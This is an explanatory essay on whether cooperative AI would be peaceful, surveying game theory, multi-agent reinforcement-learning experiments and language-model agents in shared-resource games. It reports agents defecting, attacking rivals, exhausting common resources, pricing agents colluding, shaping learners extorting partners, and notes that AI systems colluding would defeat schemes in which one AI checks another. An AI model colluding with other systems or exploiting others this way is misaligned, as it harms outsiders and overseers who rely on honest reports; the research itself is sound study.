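# Cooperative and communicative AI as a safety goal: the evidence from multi-agent research

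## The claim that cooperative AI would be peaceful, and the terms needed to test it

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can help people, machines and organisations act together for their joint benefit. It takes most of its concepts from game theory, the mathematics of situations where each party's result depends on what the others do. Many of its experiments have several artificial agents play a game together and record whether they share, trade, deceive or fight. An agent cooperates when it accepts some loss or risk to itself so that the group does better than if each member sought only its own gain. It defects when it takes the action that benefits itself and leaves the others worse off.

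Some people hope that advanced AI systems will be peaceful. They argue that interacting agents often find that they benefit from cooperating and communicating, and that more intelligent agents should discover this sooner. They conclude that advanced AI systems would tend to do both and so have little reason to fight one another or us, and that designers should encourage this tendency.

### Who makes the claim

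Softmax's *scaling alignment*, a mission essay published by the San Francisco start-up in April 2025, uses multicellular life as its model. In its account, liver and muscle cells do different things but share a deeper goal, the flourishing of the organism, and families, guilds and nations arrive at shared goals in a similar way. The company calls this "organic alignment" and opposes it to control by rules or by a master. Softmax argues that control works less well as AI improves, because a smarter subordinate is more likely to meet cases in which the rule or the master is wrong. Organic alignment should work better, because "the smarter the agent the more capable it becomes of aligning itself". Emmett Shear, one of the founders, said in an interview for Core Memory's *Emmett Shear is Back with Softmax* that the same general principles govern ant colonies, human teams and the cells of a body.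 Softmax was still making this argument in October 2026. It concedes that agents start out unaligned and have to go through a process to become aligned, which it studies by letting simulated agents learn together in simple game worlds.

A blunter version of the claim appears in *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a writer who disclaims any academic credentials. The essay describes cooperation as a "convergent attractor", a state into which complex adaptive systems tend to settle, and defection as a pathology like cancer. It argues that a system able to foresee all the consequences of defecting would see that defection wrecks the cooperative arrangements the system depends on, and that language models absorb human values along with human text. To its credit, the essay also names evidence that would overturn its claim, including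 experiments in which more intelligent artificial agents defect more. Several experiments in the following sections bear on whether they do.

The argument can be stronger than it is in either text. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) says that theories of reciprocity explain how unrelated and self-interested individuals accomplish more together than alone. The claim therefore doesn't depend on the agents being kind. Fighting also uses up resources that the fighters could have divided, so two agents able to foresee the result should both prefer some settlement to the fight, and talking makes settlements easier to find.

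The weak point is the inference that two parties will reach a settlement because both would prefer one. The biological examples don't help much with this. The cells of a body descend from one fertilised egg and carry nearly the same genes, so their interests coincide much more closely than those of two companies' AI agents.

### Cooperation as something to build

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a more careful programme, and much of the field still works within it. The paper treats cooperation as a set of problems to solve and does not forecast that AI will cooperate. It sorts the means of solving these problems into four kinds, illustrated with self-driving cars. A car needs *understanding* of what a driver cutting across three lanes is trying to do. It needs *communication* to warn the cars behind it of debris. It may need *commitment*, because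 another driver will open a gap only if the car can credibly promise to move through it and not stay in the lane. All the cars would also gain from *institutions*, such as well-designed congestion charges.

The programme also distinguishes cooperation from alignment, the problem of making an AI system want what its owner intends. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a person and their machine, and say Cooperative AI mainly concerns "horizontal" problems, between parties whose interests all deserve consideration. Solving the vertical problem would not solve the horizontal ones, because two perfectly loyal agents whose owners are in dispute will continue that dispute.

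Six years later, the emphasis is still on building the means for cooperation. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* presents a framework for comparing mechanisms that might sustain cooperation among AI agents. In *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, written for the British research funder ARIA, Obadia and Ammann (2026) write that trust between humans and machines still needs scientific, technological and institutional building blocks.

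The hopeful claim runs together three questions that can have different answers:

1. Does cooperation arise without help, among agents that merely learn and meet?
2. Does it survive among capable agents with different interests, when one of them could gain by breaking it?
3. Does cooperation among AI systems serve the people outside the group?

Agents can cooperate with one another and still harm outsiders. A price-fixing cartel, for example, can form without anyone's help and last for years while its customers pay higher prices. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment first, intelligence later* raised a harsher version of this worry with Softmax, that AI systems aligned with one another might come to regard humans as parasites on the larger whole.

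### Three kinds of game

Whether cooperation is possible depends on how far the parties' interests agree. In a *common-interest* game, whatever is better for one party is better for all. For example, when two friends carry a sofa down a staircase, neither gains if it falls. In a *zero-sum* game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as when two friends bet ten pounds against each other on a football match. *Mixed-motive* games lie between these, with interests that partly agree and partly clash, such as when two flatmates both want a clean kitchen but each would rather the other cleaned it.

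Mixed motives are the normal case. Dafoe and colleagues cite a catalogue of the simplest possible games, which have two players with two options each. If one records only how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player nearly always creates more common interest, because two of the three can join forces, "if only against the third player". The prevalence of common interest supports the claim that cooperative AI would be peaceful, but two players may also cooperate against a third, which is a reason to doubt it.

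We can learn little about cooperation from AI's most famous victories, because chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such games are also easier for a developer. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain result whatever the opponent does, so a developer can build an excellent player without knowing whom it will meet. Outside such games there is no such guarantee, and a strategy that works well with one partner may fail badly with another.

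### The prisoner's dilemma and Nash equilibrium

The simplest form of the flatmates' problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. A mixed-motive game like this, in which each party gains by defecting but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate, is a *social dilemma*.

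Mutual defection here is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. A player who switches alone from defecting to cooperating gets 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone to defecting gets 3 instead of 2. As the table shows, a Nash equilibrium is stable but can leave every player worse off than another outcome would.

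Both players understood the game perfectly and made no mistakes, so more intelligence would not have changed the outcome. Neither would a promise to cooperate, because it would not change the payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues list ways out, such as a binding commitment to cooperate if and only if the other player does, or repeating the game with no fixed end. These change the game, and somebody or something has to supply them.

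Deeper reasoning can even hurt cooperation. If two players know that they will meet exactly ten times, both defect in the tenth round because cooperating can't affect any later round. Cooperating in the ninth round then earns nothing in the tenth, so both defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Dafoe and colleagues observe that it reaches the first round only if each player knows that the other knows, and so on, through as many levels as there are rounds. Players who reason through fewer levels can sustain some cooperation. This result is theoretical and its assumptions are strict, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that understanding always favours cooperation.

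Many games have more than one equilibrium. Everyone driving on the left is stable, and so is everyone driving on the right. Sometimes one equilibrium is much worse than another. This is the main reason Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, doubt that greater capability will bring cooperation as it brought gains in reasoning and coding. Developers mostly train a system in an environment that does not adapt to it. The probability, written P(s′|s,a), that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s′* stays fixed whatever policy the system follows. After release, people, institutions and other AI systems respond to the policy, so the probabilities change. The harder the system exploits a pattern, the faster the others adapt and destroy it.

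Their illustration is a Friday evening in San Francisco on which rival reservation systems make phantom bookings, the restaurants' systems overbook in reply, and hundreds of people go without dinner beside empty tables. Every system did its job. The evening is imagined, and theirs is a position paper, so it shows how capability could fail to bring cooperation and not how often it does. (They also use "cooperation" more broadly than the sense given above, for the whole process by which a society settles on good equilibria, competition included.)

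### Two kinds of artificial agent

The evidence comes from two kinds of system that have little in common. One is the *reinforcement-learning agent*, which learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, acts and receives a number, the reward. Over many repetitions it adjusts its policy to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When several such agents learn together, each one changes the environment the others are learning about as it improves. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the field's basic difficulties.

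A *language-model agent* is developed differently. Developers first train a large model to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of human writing, then train it further to be useful, and finally let it act by choosing moves, sending messages or operating software. In many game experiments, it receives no reward. The payoffs are only described in its instructions, and its parameters don't change while it plays.

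The same behaviour can have different causes in different kinds of agent. When a reinforcement-learning agent trained from scratch defects, it does so because defecting earned reward in training. A language model may cooperate because its training text contains a lot of praise for cooperation or many textbook discussions of the same game, and it may behave differently when the experimenter rewords the story. Methods don't automatically carry over between the two kinds of agent either. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that techniques for getting reinforcement-learning agents to influence one another toward cooperation had not really been transferred to language-model agents.

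The two versions of the hopeful claim differ in the same way. Softmax relies on agents that learn to cooperate by living together, while *Attractor Basins* relies on models that inherit cooperation from human text. Evidence against one version may therefore not count against the other.

### Disposition and skill

A *cooperative skill* is an ability that cooperation requires, such as predicting what a partner will do, making oneself understood or spotting a deal that suits both sides. A *cooperative disposition* is a tendency to cooperate when one could do otherwise. Two drivers who want to let each other pass but keep swerving the same way have a cooperative disposition but lack the skill to coordinate. A negotiator who reads the other side perfectly and uses that skill to exploit them shows no such disposition.

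The prisoner's dilemma can be used to quantify the difference. Suppose an agent values each point the other player wins at *w* of its own points. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is now worth 2 + 2w and defecting is worth 3. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1 + w. Cooperating is better in both cases when *w* is greater than one half. When *w* is less than one half, defecting is better in a single round, however skilled the agent is.

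Greater intelligence very plausibly brings skill at cooperating, but it is disputed whether it also brings a disposition to cooperate. People who make the hopeful claim tend to infer the disposition from the skill without argument. Dafoe and colleagues mostly take the agents' preferences as given and ask what abilities would help them cooperate, and they warn that the same abilities can be used to exclude outsiders or to coerce. Hammond and colleagues, however, include dispositions among the things worth working on, for instance by reducing vengefulness or a habit of seeing every situation as zero-sum.

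### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues name three ways a group of AI agents can fail, based on the agents' goals and what people want from them.

*Miscoordination* is failure among agents that share a goal. For example, two self-driving cars try to make way for an ambulance, but they block the road because one learned American conventions and pulls right while the other learned Indian conventions and pulls left.

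Hammond and colleagues define *conflict* as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting, where agents' goals differ, that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for any other. This includes war, but also personal assistants that each reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that their users can choose later.

*Collusion* is cooperation that people did not want, such as pricing algorithms at rival petrol stations that learn to keep prices high.

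They expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at modelling one another. They warn that rising capability may make conflict and collusion worse, because those problems come from the agents' incentives. If they are right, progress on miscoordination, the easiest of the three failures, could look like support for the hopeful claim while the two more dangerous ones grew. These are expectations, not measurements. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind co-authored this work and the papers by Dafoe, Du, Trivedi and their colleagues, so agreement among the four should count for less than four independent opinions.

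Fixing one failure can make another more likely. The cars at the ambulance need a quick way to tell each other where they are going, but a quick channel that is also private would give two pricing agents what they need to agree on a high price.

Reducing conflict between agents can produce collusion even more directly. The table above could describe two petrol stations, where "cooperate" means "keep the price up" and "defect" means "undercut". Drivers want the price war, which leaves each station with a payoff of 1. Any method that reliably moves agents from mutual defection to mutual cooperation will also lead the stations to keep prices up, unless the agents have a way to identify games in which they should not cooperate.

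Measures that prevent collusion can also prevent useful cooperation. A regulator could cut the link between the pricing agents or train them to distrust each other's signals. The same measures would stop the restaurant assistants from agreeing to hold one table each.

An agent that can bind itself to keep a peace agreement can also bind itself to carry out a threat, as Hammond and colleagues note, though it could also bind itself never to give in to one. A general willingness to get along with other AI systems would be a fault under several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe, in which one AI system checks another's work and the designer needs it to report any problems.

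## How payoffs and scarcity push learning agents toward cooperation or conflict

The two players in the prisoner's dilemma above knew the payoffs and could reason about them. A reinforcement-learning agent has to learn what each action earns. In the one-shot game, it also learns to defect.

### Why independent learners defect

Suppose an agent keeps an estimate, Q, of what each action is worth. After taking action *a* and receiving reward *r*, it moves the estimate for that action a small step toward the reward:

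Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. This is the simplest form of *Q-learning*. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 2q + 0(1 − q) = 2q on average. Defecting earns 3q + 1(1 − q) = 2q + 1. Defecting earns one point more whatever q is, so on average the updates favour defection.

The other player is learning in the same way, so q falls. Two agents that choose at random get 1.5 points each on average. Suppose both have learned to defect but still choose at random 10% of the time to keep exploring. Each then cooperates in 5% of rounds and gets about 1.05 points on average. Learning from their own rewards has left both agents with lower scores than they got by choosing at random.

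An agent of this kind, called an *independent learner*, treats the other player as part of the environment and doesn't model how that player learns. Experiments with reinforcement learners in the prisoner's dilemma go back at least to Sandholm and Crites's *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1996). According to *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), independent learning still often drives agents to mutual defection unless somebody modifies the rewards or incentives. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) examines how reciprocity could help an agent that learns only from its own reward sustain cooperation and resist exploitation.

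The calculation above assumes that q does not depend on what the agent itself does, which can fail when an agent learns by playing against a copy of itself. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes such learners that start by always defecting and end up cooperating if their initial estimates are optimistic enough. They learn a strategy called Pavlov, which repeats a move after a high payoff and switches after a low one. Identical copies that never move at random make the same choice in every round, so they only compare mutual cooperation, worth 2 in the table, with mutual defection, worth 1. They reach cooperation sooner when the gain from it is larger.

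### Oases of cooperation

Separate learners can also come to cooperate when a game is repeated, but they don't always do so. *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) finds a frontier, based on the payoffs and the discount factor, between games in which Q-learners come to cooperate and games in which they don't. It then explores how far the same frontier explains when people cooperate.

The settings of the learning algorithm also affect whether agents cooperate. In *Oases of Cooperation*, Barnett and Burden varied these settings and what the agents could perceive of their situation. They found isolated "oases" of mutual cooperation, where a small change in the settings could cause a sharp drop into defection. Two researchers using slightly different settings could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether reinforcement learners cooperate.

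In some systems, one setting causes most of the loss of cooperation. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents that all act on a single shared neural network, and measured their cooperation after switching learning off. The agents cooperated less as exploration increased. Changing the network size, the amount of stored experience, the discount factor or the optimiser affected cooperation when exploration was weak, but none of these changes restored high cooperation when exploration was strong. A plausible reason is that an agent that randomly defects against a cooperating partner gets the highest payoff in the game and learns from it.

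This gives less reason to hope that agents will discover cooperation by themselves, because they have to explore to discover it. It also means that results from a single training configuration are weak evidence about whether agents will learn to cooperate.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

A fishing crew cooperates by fishing moderately week after week, not by making a single move, and it has to learn how to fish while it learns how much to take. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind built games with this property. In these *sequential social dilemmas*, cooperation and defection are whole policies, each consisting of many small actions.

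To check that such a game is a dilemma, the researchers measured a behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and treated policies with little of it as cooperative and policies with a lot of it as defecting. They then played the policies against each other many times and averaged the results into a two-by-two payoff table like the one for the prisoner's dilemma. In a dilemma, mutual cooperation must yield more than mutual defection, cooperating alone, and an even chance of cooperating alone or defecting alone. There must also be a reason to defect, which can be *greed* (defecting against a cooperator yields more than cooperating with it), *fear* (mutual defection yields more than cooperating alone), or both, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

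In Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth one point and grows back after a fixed delay. Players can fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed out. After 40 million steps of training, they measured attempted aggression by counting how often the agents used the beam, including misses, and dividing by the time that both players were present. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less so when apples were plentiful or removal was short. When the rate of shooting changed with further training, it almost always rose.

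Agents fought more when a hit removed a player for longer. The paper calls the length of removal the "cost" of conflict, but the player who is hit bears nearly all of it, while the shooter gets more time alone with the apples. The argument that rational agents should avoid fighting because it wastes resources therefore holds only if the agent that starts the fight bears enough of the waste.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Here the researchers measured defection by how often a wolf captured the prey alone. A larger team reward and a wider capture distance both led to more joint hunting. Sometimes the wolves met first and then hunted together, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other.

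Leibo and his co-authors then varied three properties of the agents themselves.

| What increased | Gathering | Wolfpack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on future rewards | more aggression | more lone hunting |
| Amount of stored experience | less aggression | less lone hunting |
| Size of the neural network | more aggression | less lone hunting |

The first row is surprising because patience usually supports cooperation in repeated games. In Gathering, a patient agent has more reason to shoot, since shooting takes a little time now but lets it collect more apples later. An agent that stores more experience gets more practice with the other agent's behaviour. In Gathering, this practice improves dodging the beam more than aiming it, and in Wolfpack it helps the wolves coordinate.

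Network size, the closest proxy for intelligence in these experiments, had opposite effects in the two games. Larger networks led to more attacks in Gathering and more teamwork in Wolfpack. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, an article for general readers, add that agents with larger networks tagged more often in Gathering however scarce the apples were. Leibo and colleagues explain the difference by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring the other player, but tagging that player means hitting a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easier to learn than hunting together, which requires each wolf to keep track of its partner. The extra capacity helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game.

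This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results and rests on two games. The networks were also tiny, so the Gathering result is far from enough to refute the claim in *Attractor Basins*, which its author agreed would be wrong if more intelligent agents defected more. The result does show that a weak agent may be peaceful because it lacks the skill to attack. If so, it could start attacking as it improves, without any change in its goals.

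### A shared orchard

Apples in Gathering always grow back, but *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses apples that agents can wipe out. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of regrowing an apple if more than four apples are nearby, and a 1% chance if only one or two are. If there are none nearby, nothing grows there until the game restarts.

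A single agent on its own learned to harvest sustainably. A group went through three phases:

1. For about 900 games the agents wandered around, found plenty of apples and learned not to bother with their beams.
2. Then they became too good at harvesting. They stripped the orchard about halfway through each game, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.
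3. After about 1,500 games the harvest recovered and slightly passed its original level, because the agents had learned to shoot one another. Each hit took an agent out for 25 steps, which left fewer agents picking apples and gave the trees time to recover. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used the orchard much less sustainably.

In the third phase, the orchard survived as a side effect of fighting. This wasn't cooperation, because no agent accepted a loss for the sake of the group. Judging by the total harvest alone, the group had solved its problem. Perolat's team could tell the difference because they also measured equality, how late in the game agents were still finding apples, and how much time agents spent out of action.

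In a second experiment, only one of twelve agents had a beam. That agent took over a small territory, drove the others out and harvested sustainably inside it, while the rest exhausted the apples on most of the map. Economists would expect this, because an owner who can keep others out gets the full benefit of leaving some apples on the tree, while rivals can take whatever an agent without that power leaves.

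Walls had a similar effect when every agent had a beam. On maps where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn how to guard one could take most of the rewards for a long time. On one such map, where one region was more fertile than the others, the other agents never caught up. On maps with extra entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn had no such advantage. So exclusion can protect a resource, but it leaves the excluded agents with smaller rewards.

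Late in training, an agent did better with a policy that used the beam, whatever the others did. The stable outcome was therefore for every agent to use it, although the average return was highest when seven agents did not. The agents had found a way to limit overharvesting, but it put them in another prisoner's dilemma.

### What faster simulators and language models changed

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine such games to run faster on graphics processors. A billion steps of a simple game now take under three hours, compared with about 150 and 1,300 hours in two standard training set-ups. The researchers used a different training algorithm from the one used in 2017, and compared agents that received only their own rewards with agents that shared a common reward.

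| Game | How an agent defects | Mean return, own reward | Mean return, shared reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coins | takes the other player's coins, which penalises that player | 39 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | strips a patch of apples so that it can't regrow | 67 | 420 |
| Clean Up | eats apples and leaves the river dirty, which stops apples growing | 0 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | mines iron alone when a group could mine gold | 446 | 726 |
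| Gift Refinement | keeps tokens that would gain value as gifts | 105 | 505 |

These results support the early finding. In Clean Up, self-interested agents earned nothing because none of them kept the river clean enough for apples to grow. Agents with partly shared rewards did better, which is relevant to how to train cooperative dispositions. The layout of the world also mattered, as Perolat's team had found. One defector could do severe damage in an open orchard, but it took more than one when the apples were in two separate rooms.

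Language-model agents are a harder test of the old results because they already know a great deal and can reason about sustainability in words. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put eight recent models into new versions of Clean Up and Harvest. In most runs, five copies of the same model played five trials of up to 400 steps. The agents couldn't talk to each other and had to discover hidden rules, such as which pairs of tools removed which kind of waste, but they could carry written lessons from one trial to the next.

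Every team exhausted the orchard in every trial. Most did so early and barely outperformed a simple program that ate apples as fast as possible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did much better because its agents learned to wait for apples to regrow. However, its orchard lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner after that. From the third trial on, almost all of its agents had concluded that restraint wasn't worthwhile. One agent, whose rivals were copies of the same model, wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

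In Clean Up, fewer agents did the cleaning over time for nearly every model. This may have been a sensible division of labour for Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemma 4, which both kept total cleaning and returns high. Four other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, cleaned less and earned less in later trials. Their agents saw only their own apples, so after a good trial they could easily credit their harvesting and overlook the cleaning that had made it possible.

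Guo and colleagues also put one Claude agent into a group with four different models. In Clean Up, Claude kept cleaning the river after noticing that others had stopped. Its cleaning benefited everyone and the group did well, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In Harvest, where one agent can't stop four others from picking apples, Claude gave up restraint and ate quickly, and the orchard died as fast as it did under the other models.

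These results rest on only three random configurations per game, and the ban on communication removes one of language models' main strengths. Even so, they revise the 2017 account in one respect, because more capable agents understood the resource and delayed its collapse, which wouldn't be expected if capable agents were simply more aggressive. Greater capability didn't remove the incentive to take the apples first, and *OpenSocialJax* describes the failures as delayed but not avoided.

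In simpler games the evidence on capability is less favourable. *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, found that recent language models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reason step by step first. It also cites several studies in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. A language model can work out from the instructions that 2q + 1 is greater than 2q, without needing thousands of rounds to learn it.

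### Are grid worlds too simple?

Agents collecting apples on a grid may not tell us much about AI systems that negotiate contracts or manage supply chains. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* calls the prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons natural starting points for research, but its subtitle on LessWrong begins *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*. Among the early researchers, Perolat and colleagues point out that people manage shared resources by bargaining, building consensus and appealing to local officials, none of which their agents could do, and Leibo and colleagues say their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises from habit, without deliberation.

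Even simple grid games can test the general claim that learning and repeated contact are enough to produce cooperation. If that were true, cooperation should appear on a grid, where there is less to get in its way. The games also let researchers isolate a cause. When they change only how fast apples grow back and aggression changes too, they can attribute the change to the regrowth rate without guessing at the agents' motives.

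Some evidence from outside the simulations also supports these results. Perolat's team note that territories emerged among human players in a similar laboratory game and in real fisheries. The grid's lack of institutions may make it more relevant to AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation observes that human societies restrain such conflicts through evolved traits, norms and laws, and that AI agents mostly lack corresponding mechanisms.

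This reply supports only the direction of the effects, not their size. Beam-use rates are not a sound basis for estimating how often commercial agents will sabotage each other. The network-size result in particular needs testing in systems where both attacking and cooperating are complicated. Joel Leibo co-wrote both 2017 papers and both of Guo's, so the agreement between them comes largely from within one research tradition, although they use different algorithms and very different agents.

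### What this means for design

The same learning algorithm produced peaceful agents when apples were plentiful and aggressive ones when they were scarce. Claude Opus 5.5 left apples to regrow when playing with copies of itself but stripped the trees when playing with strangers. Much of what an observer would call an agent's character therefore depends on the environment and the reward. A developer who tests purchasing agents only when supplies are plentiful learns little about how they will behave in a shortage. The tests should include shortages and partners that take more than their share.

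Developers can also look for situations where an agent gains by harming another, and change the rules there before training starts. In Gathering, a designer who lengthened the removal time to deter attacks would get more of them, because the penalty falls on the victim. Making the shooter lose points or sit out would remove the incentive. In Clean Up, it might help to show each agent how many of its apples depended on another agent's cleaning, though *OpenSocialJax* did not test this.

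Finally, developers need to repeat these tests when they make the agents more capable. They should pay most attention to harmful actions that the current agents attempt but fail to carry out, since extra capacity is most likely to change behaviour there.

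## Reciprocity: cooperation among agents that meet again

In a single prisoner's dilemma, the other player has no chance to respond to a defection. When two players may meet again, each has to weigh the extra point it could gain by defecting now against how the other will respond next time. *Reciprocity* means making one's cooperation depend on how the other party has behaved. It can make cooperation worthwhile even for players who care only about their own scores.

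### When another round is likely enough

Keep the payoffs used so far: 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. After every round there is a chance δ that the players meet again. Suppose B plays *grim trigger*, which means that it cooperates until A defects once and then defects for ever. If A always cooperates, its expected total is

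2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

If A defects in the first round, it gets 3 now and at best 1 in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. With a 90% chance of another round, A expects 20 points from cooperating and 12 from defecting. With a 25% chance, A expects about 2.7 from cooperating and 3.3 from defecting, so even the threat of permanent retaliation doesn't deter it. A learning agent's discount factor has the same effect as δ, because it also reduces the weight of later rounds.

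Milder threats can work too. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Each defection against it gains one extra point now and loses two points in the next round, if there is one, so the threshold is again one half.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous with computer tournaments in the late 1970s and early 1980s, in which programs played the repeated game against one another. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent within a match, because it defects only in reply to a defection. It still had the highest total over many matches, ahead of far more elaborate programs, because it gained from cooperating with every program that cooperated in return and lost little to the rest. This success depended on the other entrants, and in a field of programs that always defect, tit-for-tat would come narrowly last.

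Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The best response to a player that always defects is to defect too, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium however long the game lasts. A population can move from defection to cooperation if enough players reciprocate. Suppose δ is 0.9, players meet at random, and each either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. Two tit-for-tat players earn 20 points each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When a defector meets a tit-for-tat player, the defector earns 12 and the tit-for-tat player earns 9. Tit-for-tat then earns more on average once it makes up more than a ninth of the population. Below that share, it earns less than defection and tends to die out.

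### How one mistake starts a feud

Tit-for-tat handles errors badly. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and A defects once by accident. In the next round, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. A then copies B's defection, and the two keep alternating. Each now averages 1.5 points a round instead of 2. A second accident can restore cooperation or lead to steady mutual defection. Two grim-trigger players reach steady mutual defection after a single accident and never leave it.

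Forgiveness helps end feuds. The version of *generous tit-for-tat* programmed for the tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) ignores a defection 10% of the time. Since one player faces a defection in each round of a feud, the feud lasts ten rounds on average. Pavlov, which some of the self-play learners described earlier arrived at, recovers faster. After one accidental defection, both players defect once and then return to cooperating. However, a player that always defects can exploit Pavlov every second round.

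Too much forgiveness removes the deterrent. If a player ignores a share *f* of defections, the other side loses 2δ(1 − f) points on average for each defection. To deter defection, this loss must be at least as large as the 1 point gained by defecting. When δ is 0.9, a player can forgive up to about 44% of defections before defecting becomes profitable.

### Shaping another learner

Cooperative equilibria exist when δ is high, but independent learners often fail to learn them. *Opponent shaping* can help agents reach them, because a shaping agent accounts for how its actions change what the other agent learns. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2018.

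Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the settings of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected rewards. LOLA then works as follows:

1. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises its reward while θ₂ stays fixed. This direction is the gradient ∂V₁/∂θ₁.
2. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take an ordinary learning step of its own, Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the learning rate.
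3. The LOLA agent tries to raise its reward as it will be after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the gradient gains an extra term:

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first bracket in the extra term measures how much the agent gains when the other agent changes its policy, and the second measures how much the agent can steer the other's learning.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the extra term is zero. If A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q, B's expected payoff is 2p + 1 − q. B gains by lowering q whatever p is, so A cannot influence what B learns.

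Repetition gives A that influence. Suppose A answers B's cooperation with cooperation a share *r* of the time and always answers defection with defection, while B cooperates in a share *q* of rounds regardless of what A does. Over a long game, A averages 2q + 1 − rq points a round and B averages 2rq + 1 − q. An ordinary learner in A's position has a gradient of −q, so it learns to reciprocate less. B's gradient is 2r − 1, so B learns to cooperate more whenever *r* is above one half. LOLA accounts for A's effect on B's learning by adding 2η(2 − r) to A's gradient. If *r* and *q* are both 0.5 and η is 0.2, A's gradient changes from −0.5 to +0.1, and A learns to reciprocate more. In Foerster's experiments, two LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to play much like tit-for-tat, while two ordinary learners ended up defecting.

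### A shaper can also extort

The same example shows how shaping can go wrong. Once B cooperates a lot, A does best to set *r* only just above one half, because B still gains slightly by cooperating. B ends up cooperating in every round, and A gets almost 2.5 points a round while B gets barely more than 1, the payoff from mutual defection. Game theorists call this *extortion*. If B refused to cooperate unless A reciprocated at least 90% of the time, A's best reply would be to do so, and A would get 2.1 points a round and B 1.8. An ordinary learner would not refuse, because it changes its behavior in whatever direction raises its own payoff, even slightly.

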